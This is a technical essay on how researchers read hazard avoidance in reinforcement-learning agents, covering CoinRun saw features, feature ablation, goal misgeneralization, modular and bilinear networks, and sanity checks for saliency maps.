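Sometimes a saw feature responds when there is no saw. The 2020 researchers looked for moments when play turned out much better or worse than the value estimates had predicted, and found one where the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent for a single time step. The saw feature had responded to the grey-blue character, which was crouching against a mottled background. There was a real saw on the screen too, but most of the fall came from the character. In another case, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin.

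The researchers say that neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. But a viewer who saw only the frame with the crouching character would have seen a large patch of negative attribution from the saw feature, and might have concluded that the agent was about to dodge something.

Dataset examples can hide much more common errors. One of the 2020 researchers warned about a feature they had labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's 2021 post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. All the feature's dataset examples contained saws, but in actual play it often responded to platforms without saws.

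This happens because dataset examples show only the strongest activations. Suppose a platform adds 1 to the feature's activation and a saw adds 0.2. The two together then produce an activation of 1.2, so the strongest examples will all contain saws, even though the feature is mainly a platform detector. Examples with moderate activations would reveal the mistake, as would counting how often the feature is active without a saw on the screen.

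The sign of an attribution can also be wrong, or at least not what a person would expect. In one frame, the saw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it. The researchers' best guess is that this happens because some things tend to occur together. For example, the end of a level always has both a coin and a long wall. If the value estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. The estimate would be the same in every frame that contained both, but in the second case the wall would have negative attribution, as if it were bad for the agent.

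The same could happen with hazards. If saws usually stood on one kind of platform, the network could subtract 3 per cent for the platform and add 1 per cent for the saw. The saw would appear as good news, even though the two together correctly lowered the estimate. Langosco and colleagues used a simpler gradient method on their own CoinRun agent and also found that saws sometimes had positive attribution. They decided to ignore the signs of the attributions and use only their size, which is sensible but no longer distinguishes good news from bad.

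Attributions were strangest in unusual frames. When the network mistook the crouching character for a saw, most features had large amounts of both positive and negative attribution, and a significant part of the total didn't belong to any labelled feature. The researchers had no good explanation. Such strange attributions are a problem for studying hazards, because the moments just before an accident are also likely to be unusual.

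The visualisations were more helpful when the researchers went through the agent's failures step by step. In one, an enemy hid a saw while the character was in the air, and the agent steered too far right to avoid the saw when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed down, apparently to delay a jump, and stepped off a box onto an enemy. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers chose the examples by hand and didn't test the explanations by replaying the episodes with, say, the enemy removed.

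### Blinding the agent to saws

The researchers tested their features by removing them. A feature is a list v of 32 numbers, one for each channel. To remove it, they used the projection matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything as it is, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. Multiplying the activations a at some position by P gives

Pa = a − v (vᵀa) / ‖v‖²

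Multiplying a by P subtracts the part of a that lies along v and keeps the rest. The researchers multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P so that this layer would ignore the feature wherever it occurred. Most features were close to single channels, so the edit usually had nearly the same effect as cutting one channel's connections to the next layer. They didn't train the network further.

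They made one network without the saw feature and another without the feature for enemies moving left. They ran each on 10,000 levels, and also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible saws. The table shows the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure:

| Network and game | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
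| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature increased the number of levels in which the agent died on a saw from 37 to 1,276. Its failures with enemies hardly changed, so the edit had not simply made the agent play worse in general. This is strong evidence that the feature helps the agent avoid saws. The visualisation had shown only that the feature affected the value estimate, which the agent doesn't use to choose its actions. The extra deaths must therefore have come from changes in the action scores.

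When the saws were invisible but just as deadly, a saw killed the agent in 32.20 per cent of levels. This shows that the agent's low contact rate with visible saws depended on seeing them. A safe run therefore proves little about whether an agent has learned to avoid saws, because an agent that could not see them still got through about two thirds of the levels without hitting one.

If removing the feature had made the agent completely blind to saws, its failure rate should have risen to about 32.20 per cent as well. The share of that rise which the edit actually produced is

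(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 0.39

The edit therefore caused about 39 per cent of the extra failures that complete blindness would have caused. The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure to remove more features, but couldn't get beyond about 50 per cent without damaging the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has ways of detecting saws besides the feature they had found.

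This seems right, but the 39 per cent figure measures deaths, not the feature's share of the network's information about saws. Deaths needn't rise in proportion to the information lost. An agent might dodge most saws with a fairly weak signal and start to fail only when hardly any signal was left, in which case the feature could carry well over 39 per cent of the information. The remainder does show that the agent doesn't rely on this feature alone to avoid saws. It also means that somebody who watched only this feature would miss some of the times the agent detects a saw.

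The enemy edit was less selective. Deaths from enemies moving left rose from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent of levels, as intended, but deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction. The agent may have failed to detect an enemy moving left, which then turned round before the collision and was counted as moving right.

That explanation is plausible. Deaths rose from 12 to 97 in 10,000 levels, which is far too large an increase to be chance, so the researchers' statement that the edits had no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities depends on this explanation. But the edit may also have made the agent slightly worse at detecting enemies that had been moving right all along. Running the edited network in a game where enemies never turned round would separate these explanations. The researchers also didn't report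 a test with invisible enemies, so we can't calculate how blind to enemies the agent became.

### Why some agents have readable features

The researchers found the network's other layers much harder to interpret. The earlier layers seemed to have memorised the colour patterns of the few images the game uses, and the later ones responded to confusing mixtures of objects. Only the third layer dealt mainly with whole objects, and CoinRun's level generator varies the arrangement of objects but not the look of a saw or the rules of the game.

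This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that people can usually make sense of a network's features at one level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if the training examples vary enough at that level. The "only if" part makes sense because an agent that always meets the same few game levels can succeed by memorising them, without a general saw detector. The "if" part is meant more loosely, since variety won't produce an understandable feature for something that doesn't matter to the task.

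To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers separately judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were. The table gives the averages, along with the lowest and highest of the four ratings:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable features, average | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.75–52.5% |
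| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.25–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.75–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.75–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96.25% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so their training scores do not show these differences. An agent trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly through the level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. The features it used for this responded to irrelevant background objects.

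The ratings have some weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The raters didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess it from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. The two raters could also disagree widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent.

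The criteria are arguably a bigger problem. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and its attributions made sense, which meant, for example, that background objects shouldn't matter. An agent that navigated by a particular cloud would therefore score badly even if the picture showed this clearly. To some extent, the ratings measure whether the agent solved the game the way a person would expect.

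The experiment also can't separate variety from generalisation, because agents trained on more levels were better at new levels too. The researchers still consider the hypothesis "highly unproven". The table does show quite well that a lack of readable features is poor evidence that an agent hasn't learned to avoid hazards. The agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90 per cent of new ones, although the raters could make sense of only about a third of their features, so they must have been getting past many saws using features that nobody could label.

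### Images made to activate a feature

Dataset examples show only what has appeared in recorded play. Another method makes a new image for each feature by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the feature's activation. With networks that classify photographs, this can produce recognisable shapes.

Optimising images to activate channels in the CoinRun agent produced shapeless clouds of colour, except in the first layer. The researchers shifted the image slightly between adjustments, penalised extreme colours, aimed for different combinations of channels and retrained the agent with newly generated pictures of the game's objects, but none of this noticeably helped. Rupprecht and colleagues had the same trouble with Atari agents. Their optimised images strongly activated the intended output but looked nothing like the game, so they trained a generator to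 produce realistic frames instead.

The 2020 researchers suspect that CoinRun doesn't require much vision. An agent can identify a saw from a small arrangement of pixels that occurs nowhere else in the game. This works on real frames, but many images that look nothing like a saw could contain the same arrangement. The clouds are therefore no reason to think that the agent can't detect saws, and the same network avoided nearly all of them.

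Optimised images seem to have worked better for a simulated drone. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, trained policies that could turn left, go forward or turn right, and rewarded them for collecting cubes. Instead of a feature, they maximised the probability of an action:

s* = argmaxₛ π(a|s)

Here s* is the image that makes action a as likely as possible. These images differed across three policies. For a policy that collected nearly every cube, the image for "left" had something blocking the left of the camera's view, and the images for "forward" and "right" followed the same pattern. For a policy that had barely trained, all three images looked like noise. A third policy had learned to go only forward or right, and only its image for "right" made sense.

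These images are about actions, so they contain the directional information that a picture of the value estimate lacks. But they don't show whether the blocking object is a hazard. The drone turned towards the object on the left because it was a cube, and cubes earned a reward. Someone who didn't know this might take the object for an obstacle and expect the drone to turn away. If the drone had learned to avoid cubes, the image for "left" should have shown one on the right.

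The method also finds the image that makes an action most likely, but it doesn't show how likely that action is. The policy that never turned left still had a slight response to an object on the left in its image for "left", but its preference for going forward always outweighed that response. Luo and colleagues also made a picture in which they arranged recorded views by similarity and coloured each one by the action taken. The policy's behaviour was easier to see there because the picture contained no left turns.

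The drone study has an advantage over many others because its three policies behaved in known and different ways, and the images differed accordingly. Still, it would have been easy to put a cube on each side of the drone and record the action probabilities. The contrast with CoinRun may arise because a nearby cube fills much of the drone's view, so even a crude blob in the right place is informative. A blob would reveal very little about a saw that covers a few pixels.

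### A coin feature and a coin that moved

The 2020 agent had a coin feature as well as a saw feature, and its attributions suggested that it valued the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco tested this agent on levels where the coin was not at the end, it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The coin feature had looked as convincing as the saw feature, but the original researchers had tested only the saw and enemy features by removing them. Removing the coin feature would presumably have had little effect on how many ordinary levels the agent completed, since running to the right was enough to complete them.

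jbkjr and Langosco then used the same interface on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had any positive attribution. When they recalculated the features from these levels, several had many coins in their dataset examples, and some of these also had saws or coloured ground in them. None of the features seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings.

The comment about the platform feature also gives reasons for caution here. The moved-coin levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, without the velocity squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. Recalculating the features may also have removed the coin feature from the list because it had become less important, even if it still existed in the network. A weaker attribution could mean either that the feature responded less to the coin or that later layers made less use of it. A direct comparison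 would keep the original features and measure their activations and attributions separately.

Making the coin invisible tests the agent's behaviour more clearly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the moved coin, so it evidently collected the moved coin only by accident.

These agents still got past saws, enemies and chasms while ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues describe this as keeping the capability but pursuing the wrong goal. The evidence that the agents kept the capability is mostly that they still reached the end of the level. The figures for agents that died or got stuck come from levels where the coin was usually in its normal place, and don't break down deaths by hazard. Still, an agent that could no longer dodge hazards would not often have reached the end.

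The difference between coins and hazards makes sense given how the agents were trained. Saws and enemies appeared in many different places, so an agent had to respond to their positions, but it didn't need to look for the coin, which was always at the end. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

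Behaviour towards hazards can go wrong in the same way if training doesn't vary the hazards enough. In another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents collected apples on a grid while monsters chased them. Collecting a shield earned no reward, but the shield would destroy the next monster to attack and be used up. One group of agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. A picture of their movements would have suggested great caution, even though the hazard was gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the grid without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

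## Reading avoidance from the network's weights

Unlike dataset examples and attributions, the weights don't depend on which levels the agent played, so a researcher could in principle use them to work out how the agent would react to a saw somewhere it has never encountered one. This is easy in a very small network, where the signs of the weights show avoidance directly.

### Two sensors and two turns

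Suppose a robot has a sensor on each side, which outputs 1 if there is an obstacle on that side and 0 if there isn't. At every step it turns either left or right. Its policy consists of four weights:

| | Score for turning left | Score for turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Left sensor | −2 | +2 |
| Right sensor | +2 | −2 |

With no obstacle, both scores are 0 and the probability of turning left is 0.5. If the only obstacle is on the left, the scores are −2 and +2, and softmax gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 0.02. If there is an obstacle on the right, adding one on the left lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.5. We can therefore tell from the weights, without running the robot, that an obstacle on the left makes it less likely to turn left in every situation its sensors can distinguish.

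Even here, a single weight can be misleading, because softmax depends on the difference between the scores. Suppose the left sensor's weights were +1 for turning left and +3 for turning right. The positive weight for turning left might suggest that the obstacle attracts the robot, but an obstacle on the left would still reduce the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 0.12.

The weights also don't show what the sensors detect. If the sensors detected charging stations instead of hazards, the same table would describe a robot that turns away from them.

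### One hidden layer

Now suppose the robot also has to reach a goal. Let o be 1 if there is an obstacle on the left, and g be 1 if the goal is on the left. Between these inputs and the scores is a hidden layer of three units:

A = max(0, o)

B = max(0, g)

C = max(0, o + g − 1)

The score for turning right minus the score for turning left is

D = 2A − B − 4C

and the probability of turning left is 1 / (1 + e^D). The four possible inputs give these results:

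| Obstacle on left | Goal on left | A | B | C | D | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.95 |

The obstacle makes the robot turn away when there is no goal, but makes it more likely to turn into the obstacle when the goal is on the same side.

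Whether the robot avoids the obstacle depends on where the goal is, because unit C is active only when the obstacle and the goal are on the same side. Tracing the obstacle sensor through unit A alone gives two positive weights, 1 and 2, which can lead to the wrong conclusion that the robot avoids obstacles regardless of the goal. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives 1 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = −2, which wrongly suggests that the obstacle always attracts the robot.

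Larger networks of this type repeat the same step. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), which is about policies whose weights a language model writes directly as numbers, gives the general formula. The units hᵢ of layer i are

hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ contains the layer's weights and bᵢ its constants. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole network is linear, and the combined effect of an input has a fixed sign. But a network with two hidden layers of 32 units has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns of active and inactive units, about 18 billion billion, although many of them may never occur.

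Sometimes part of the behaviour comes from software outside the network. The policies in that paper take the action with the largest output, but if this action isn't available, the software picks the first available one in alphabetical order. Anyone predicting the action from a picture of the weights would get it wrong for those states.

### A network that splits into modules

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to read. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this with several small tasks in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. In one, an agent on a four-by-four grid has to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. It receives the coordinates of the goal and of each obstacle relative to itself, and can move left, right, up or down. Reaching the goal earns one point. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode without a penalty, as in CoinRun.

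They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation. The policy network has two hidden layers of 32 units, which the researchers laid out in rows, one per layer. They then added a penalty for each weight w that depends on the distance d between the units it connects:

penalty = λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

The distance is 1 for units directly in line and up to about 1.41 for units at opposite ends of their rows. Before it is multiplied by λ, which sets its strength, the penalty for a weight of 1 is about 0.05 on the shortest connection and 0.38 on the longest. Because of the logarithm, a few large weights add less to the penalty than many small ones with the same total. At the longest distance, two weights of 1 add 0.76, but a single weight of 2 adds 0.66.

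During training, the program also swapped units within their rows if this reduced the penalty. The researchers then deleted every weight smaller than 1 per cent of the largest in its layer and trained the network a little longer without the penalty.

As λ increased, the plotted networks separated into modules. One module connected the horizontal coordinates to the actions left and right, and another the vertical coordinates to up and down. A three-dimensional version of the task produced three modules. By the time modules appeared, the networks for the two-dimensional grid had 90.5 per cent fewer parameters than ordinary ones, and their average return was 11.4 per cent lower. In a task with two keys and no moving obstacles, the return was only 0.8 per cent lower.

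In studying avoidance, these plots are most useful for ruling it out. As λ increased, the networks relied increasingly on the goal's coordinates over the obstacles', until they used only the goal's. If an obstacle's coordinates have no path to the actions, the policy can't respond to that obstacle in any situation. A dark obstacle on a saliency map would be much weaker evidence, because the map covers only one observation.

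Tidy modules aren't a sign of avoidance, because a network that uses only the goal can have them too. A path from the obstacle inputs to the actions shows that obstacles can affect the agent's choice, but the path passes through two hidden layers, so the agent could be turning towards the obstacles rather than away from them.

### Disabling one module

The researchers changed the weights of trained networks to check what the modules do. The project page, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, describes replacing every parameter in one module with −5. The agent could then no longer move up or down but, according to the page, could still move left and right towards the goal "and not onto obstacles".

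The later paper uses −50 instead and gives more detailed figures, each from 10,000 episodes. In the three-dimensional task, making this change to the forward-and-backward module reduced forward and backward moves from 36.12 to 6.34 per cent of all actions. The equivalent reductions were from 42.55 to 6.18 per cent for the left-and-right module and from 21.33 to 6.02 per cent for the up-and-down module. This is good evidence that each module controls movement along one axis.

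The evidence about obstacles is much weaker. Soligo and colleagues note that the proportion of actions ending in failure did not rise when they disabled a module, and infer that the remaining modules could still make good decisions. In fact, this proportion fell sharply. But their published figures also allow us to calculate how many episodes failed and how long the episodes lasted:

| Three-dimensional network | Actions ending in failure | Episodes ending in failure | Average actions per episode |
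|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.9% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Forward-and-backward module set to −50 | 2.4% | 60% | 25 |
| Same module with all signs reversed | 1.4% | 86% | 62 |

Failures per action fell mainly because the agent took far more actions in each episode. The network with reversed signs has the lowest rate of the three, although it reached the goal in only 14 per cent of episodes. A low rate of failure per action therefore does not show that a network makes good decisions.

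An episode in this task fails if the agent hits an obstacle or runs out of time after 100 steps. With the module set to −50, episodes lasted 25 steps on average, so at most about a quarter of them could have run out of time. At least 35 per cent must therefore have ended in a collision, compared with at most 23 per cent for the unchanged network. Disabling the module made the agent more likely to hit an obstacle before an episode ended, even though it had fewer collisions per action. An agent could also have few collisions per action without responding to obstacles at all, if it spent many of its moves pushing against a wall.

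The key task has a similar problem. Taking the wrong key ends the episode without a reward, so the wrong key counts as a hazard. In one network, reversing the signs of the up-and-down module changed the ratio of successes to failures on up-and-down moves from 37:1 to 1:103. Only about one such move in 100 ended in failure, roughly what we would expect from an agent that wanders until it reaches the 100-step limit, so the change in ratio doesn't by itself show that the agent had started to seek out the wrong key.

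The experiments therefore show that the modules control movement along an axis rather than obstacle avoidance. Each module processed the coordinates of the goal and the obstacles together, so disabling it affected how the agent responded to both. Removing only the obstacle coordinates would have been a more specific test, similar to the edit that made the CoinRun agent partly blind to saws.

### What an unexpected connection can reveal

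The same training method did reveal a weakness in an agent that plays Pong. Its network shrank to a single module that was still strongly connected to the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always tries to follow the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's position. An agent that relies on the paddle may play badly against an opponent that moves differently. Soligo and colleagues trained new agents without the paddle's position as an input, and these could still win every game.

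Other researchers had already found this weakness, so the plot wasn't an entirely independent discovery. Still, the example suggests how weight pictures could help in studying hazards. If an agent in a driving game had strong weights on the colour of the road but very weak ones on the positions of other cars, its good safety record would be worth re-examining.

A module that stands out in a plot may also contribute very little. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a task called CartPole. Their networks had a controller of 36 units, two intermediate modules and two action modules. Under two of the training methods, the modules were clearly visible in the plots, but the paper concludes that the policy depended on direct connections rather than on the intermediate modules. Someone who assumed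 that a prominent module detects danger would have picked the wrong part of the network.

### Bilinear layers

Another way to make weights readable is to change how the units work. The units in the earlier examples are hard to read because each can switch on or off depending on the rest of the input. A bilinear layer avoids this switching because each of its outputs is the product of two weighted sums of the same inputs. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to analyse such a layer from its weights alone.

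If x is the list of inputs, and w and v are two lists of weights, the output is

(wᵀx)(vᵀx) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ)

Q is a table that contains a number for every pair of inputs. Expressions like xᵀQx are known as quadratic forms. Because Q is symmetric, it can be written in terms of eigenvectors uᵢ, which are directions at right angles to each other, and eigenvalues λᵢ, which are ordinary numbers:

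xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(uᵢᵀx)²

Each term depends on only one direction, and its eigenvalue determines whether it raises or lowers the output. The same method works for any weighted combination of outputs, such as the score for an action. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a researcher can look at just their eigenvectors.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose a robot has one obstacle nearby, at position p, where p is −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead and 1 for right. The layer receives p and a constant 1, so x = (p, 1). With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the output is p × 1 = p. We can treat this output as the score for turning left minus the score for turning right.

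Q then has 0 in both diagonal places and ½ in the other two. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The output is therefore

¼(p + 1)² − ¼(p − 1)²

For an obstacle on the right, this is 1 − 0 = 1, so the robot favours turning left. For an obstacle on the left, it is 0 − 1 = −1, so the robot favours turning right. The two terms cancel for an obstacle straight ahead. The eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue responds most to an obstacle on the right, and the other eigenvector responds most to one on the left, so the weights show avoidance on both sides.

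Without the constant input, every term would be the square of a multiple of p, so −1 and 1 would give the same output. The robot would then turn the same way whichever side the obstacle was on.

The squaring also makes pictures of eigenvectors ambiguous, because reversing all the signs in an eigenvector changes nothing. Pearce and colleagues explain that an image can activate an eigenvector strongly by matching its positive parts or its negative parts, but not both at once. An earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found eigenvectors for handwritten digits whose positive and negative parts seemed to show the digit in different orientations. If an eigenvector had a saw in its positive part and a coin in its negative part, the two objects could have the same effect along that direction.

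There is some evidence that the method can recover what a network has learned. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on another researcher's puzzle, which involves classifying images by whether they resemble a hidden target or its negative. The weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the right comparison. But this network had only one bilinear layer. According to *Weight-based Decomposition*, the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 100 dimensions and three layers, there would be a million.

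### Eigenfilters in a maze agent

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) applied the idea to agents that see images by replacing the usual units in a convolutional network with bilinear ones. A bilinear convolution works on small patches of its input, so its eigenvectors are small filters, which they call eigenfilters. The bilinear agents did about as well as ordinary ones in several games, and occasionally better. They then examined the internals of an agent for the mouse-and-cheese maze game.

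The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects something from a layer's activations, to tell whether there was cheese at one particular position. They trained it on 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. Its accuracy was above 99 per cent on many of the layers.

The probe's weights were then split into components, each combining a pattern across channels with a pattern across positions. The top component explained 30 per cent of the variance, and it took 16 components to explain at least 90 per cent. A picture based on the top component alone therefore leaves out most of what the probe uses.

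The researchers calculated which eigenfilters in the preceding layer contributed to the channel pattern of that top component. The most important positive eigenfilter responded to various patterns in the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The most important negative one reduced the response to the other patterns without cancelling the response to cheese, so together they worked as a cheese detector. The positive filter would have been easy to mislabel from a picture of its weights alone.

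Many eigenvectors affected each of the agent's action scores, but keeping only the top one for each action was enough for the agent to solve nearly all the mazes. This suggests that the final choice of action depends on only a small part of the layer. Even with one eigenvector per action, the policy isn't easy to read, because these eigenvectors act on the activations of earlier layers and not on pixels.

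Keeping two eigenfilters for each channel also restored the agent's full performance, but this follows from the algebra. A single channel multiplies two weighted sums, so its Q has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, as in the robot example, and keeping two eigenfilters removes nothing.

Oozeer and colleagues interpreted a goal object but no hazard. They also trained agents on DodgeBall, a game in which the player has to dodge balls thrown by enemies, but didn't interpret those agents. Solving a maze requires finding the cheese, and nothing in the maze can kill the mouse, so an agent's success there wouldn't reveal whether removing most of the eigenvectors had destroyed its ability to dodge. Repeating the experiment in DodgeBall and counting how often a ball hit the player would show whether one eigenvector per action is also enough for avoidance.

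The researchers also found it hard to interpret the network without data. The cheese detector depended on 4,000 labelled mazes, and the dataset examples for individual eigenvectors were usually uninformative. The method therefore combines the two approaches, using recorded images to help find a direction and the weights to show how the network computes it.

### Every input, but not how often it occurs

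The weights determine the network's output for every possible input, so examining them can reveal problems that ordinary images would miss. Pearce and colleagues noticed that some of their digit classifiers had eigenvectors with large values at the outer edge of the image. They used the weights to build a pattern that changed only edge pixels. Adding it to images made the classifier mistake other digits for the one they had chosen. Dataset examples would be unlikely to reveal this, because those pixels are active in less than 1 per cent of images.

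But the weights don't show how often such inputs occur. In the example with a hidden layer, the robot turns into an obstacle with probability 0.95 when the goal is on the same side. The table is the same whether the environment puts the two on the same side half the time or never.

Saliency maps and dataset examples have the opposite limitation, since they cover only observations that occurred. Whichever method researchers use, they need information about the environment to know an agent's rate of contact with hazards. They have more reason to study the weights if they want to know what the agent might do in a new place.

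The research group EleutherAI used both to study an agent that chops down trees in Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft. They began without real screenshots. The weights leading to the policy overlapped with those leading to the value estimate more than chance would predict, which suggested that the two used the same features. They also generated images that made the agent turn left or right, and guessed from these that it turned towards rough textures, though they called this evidence "very flimsy".

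Real screenshots were more informative. When the researchers mirrored an image, the agent's preference for left or right reversed. The agent still turned towards trees at night, when they were brighter than their surroundings instead of darker, so it wasn't simply following dark areas. The researchers later found units that responded to trees, but further study of the network brought diminishing returns. They thought it would have been much harder to understand the policy without knowing the game and the training objective.

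Language models may take over some of this work, but they too can receive more than the weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to explain why a small policy network failed, identify the weights responsible and repair them. The network has only two inputs and 4,547 weights, but the prompt also included the environment's code and a recording of an episode, so Claude could check which inputs the network had received.

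## What one picture leaves undecided and how to test it

People read policy maps, saliency maps, feature pictures and weight plots in different ways, but they usually get from the picture to a claim about avoidance by the same argument. For a saliency map of a CoinRun frame, it runs:

1. The saw is bright on the map.
2. The network therefore represents the saw as a hazard.
3. That representation therefore makes the agent jump.
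4. The agent will therefore avoid saws in levels where nobody has tested it.

If each of the four statements has an 80 per cent chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The agent may still avoid saws if the argument fails, but the map would no longer be a reason to think so.

### Whether the map depends on what the network learned

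The saw is bright in the picture, but a method that simply highlighted edges would also make it bright, because a saw has sharp edges. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers.

The weight test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and produces a new map after each step. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so the map should change greatly. The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise its training images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

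Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

Integrated gradients, the method behind the CoinRun attributions, gave a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised. But the signs of the attributions stopped correlating with those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers changed.

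This happens because the method multiplies each input by an averaged gradient. Suppose the background pixels are 0, three saw pixels are 1, and the averaged gradients for the saw pixels are −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The background gets zero attribution and the saw stands out. If random weights change those gradients to 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, the saw still stands out, but its attributions have the opposite signs.

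The CoinRun researchers applied the method to the third layer's activations rather than to pixels, so these results don't carry over exactly. But the method still multiplies by the activation, so an inactive channel gets zero attribution whatever the later layers do. If a channel is active only at the saw, its attribution will appear at the saw even if the later layers are random. The position of a coloured patch is therefore weak evidence about what those layers learned. Its sign depends on them much more, but Langosco and colleagues decided to ignore signs because saws sometimes received positive attribution.

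Reinforcement-learning agents have no labels to shuffle, but researchers could make a similar comparison by training a second agent in a version of CoinRun where saws are harmless. If saws were just as bright on that agent's maps, their brightness would not be evidence that either agent had learned about danger.

### The same test on Atari agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) ran the weight test on four Deep Q-Network agents, using 1,000 states from each of Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. It compared five methods that alter parts of the image and measure the change in output.

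Most of the maps depended on the weights, but those from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious weakness for judging avoidance, because the output layer turns the network's internal activations into a number for each action. A map that hardly depends on that layer can't show why the agent jumped instead of walking on.

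Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Counting only the change for the chosen action, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

The algebra suggests why. Let Δh be the change that blurring causes in the last hidden layer, and let W be the weights of the output layer. The saliency is then ½‖WΔh‖². If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are m actions, its average is

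½ m σ² ‖Δh‖²

A random output layer therefore tends to give a map that is bright wherever blurring changes the hidden layer a lot, and a trained one may well highlight mostly the same places. The change in a single action's output is wᵀΔh, where w is that action's row of weights and Δh is the change in the hidden layer. This can be positive in one place and negative in the next, so random weights scramble the map.

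Huber, Limmer and André also tested whether the brightest pixels really mattered most. They started with a completely altered frame, restored 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2 per cent of the frame) from brightest to darkest, and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. They did this for the Q-value and for the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is how much better an action is than the state's value. The advantage matters more for avoidance, because it reflects the choice between actions.

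No method did well on every measure. When the altered pixels had random colours, randomly generated maps beat all the methods on the advantage measure in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Methods scored better when they altered pixels in a similar way to the test, so part of each score depends on the kind of alteration rather than on the agent.

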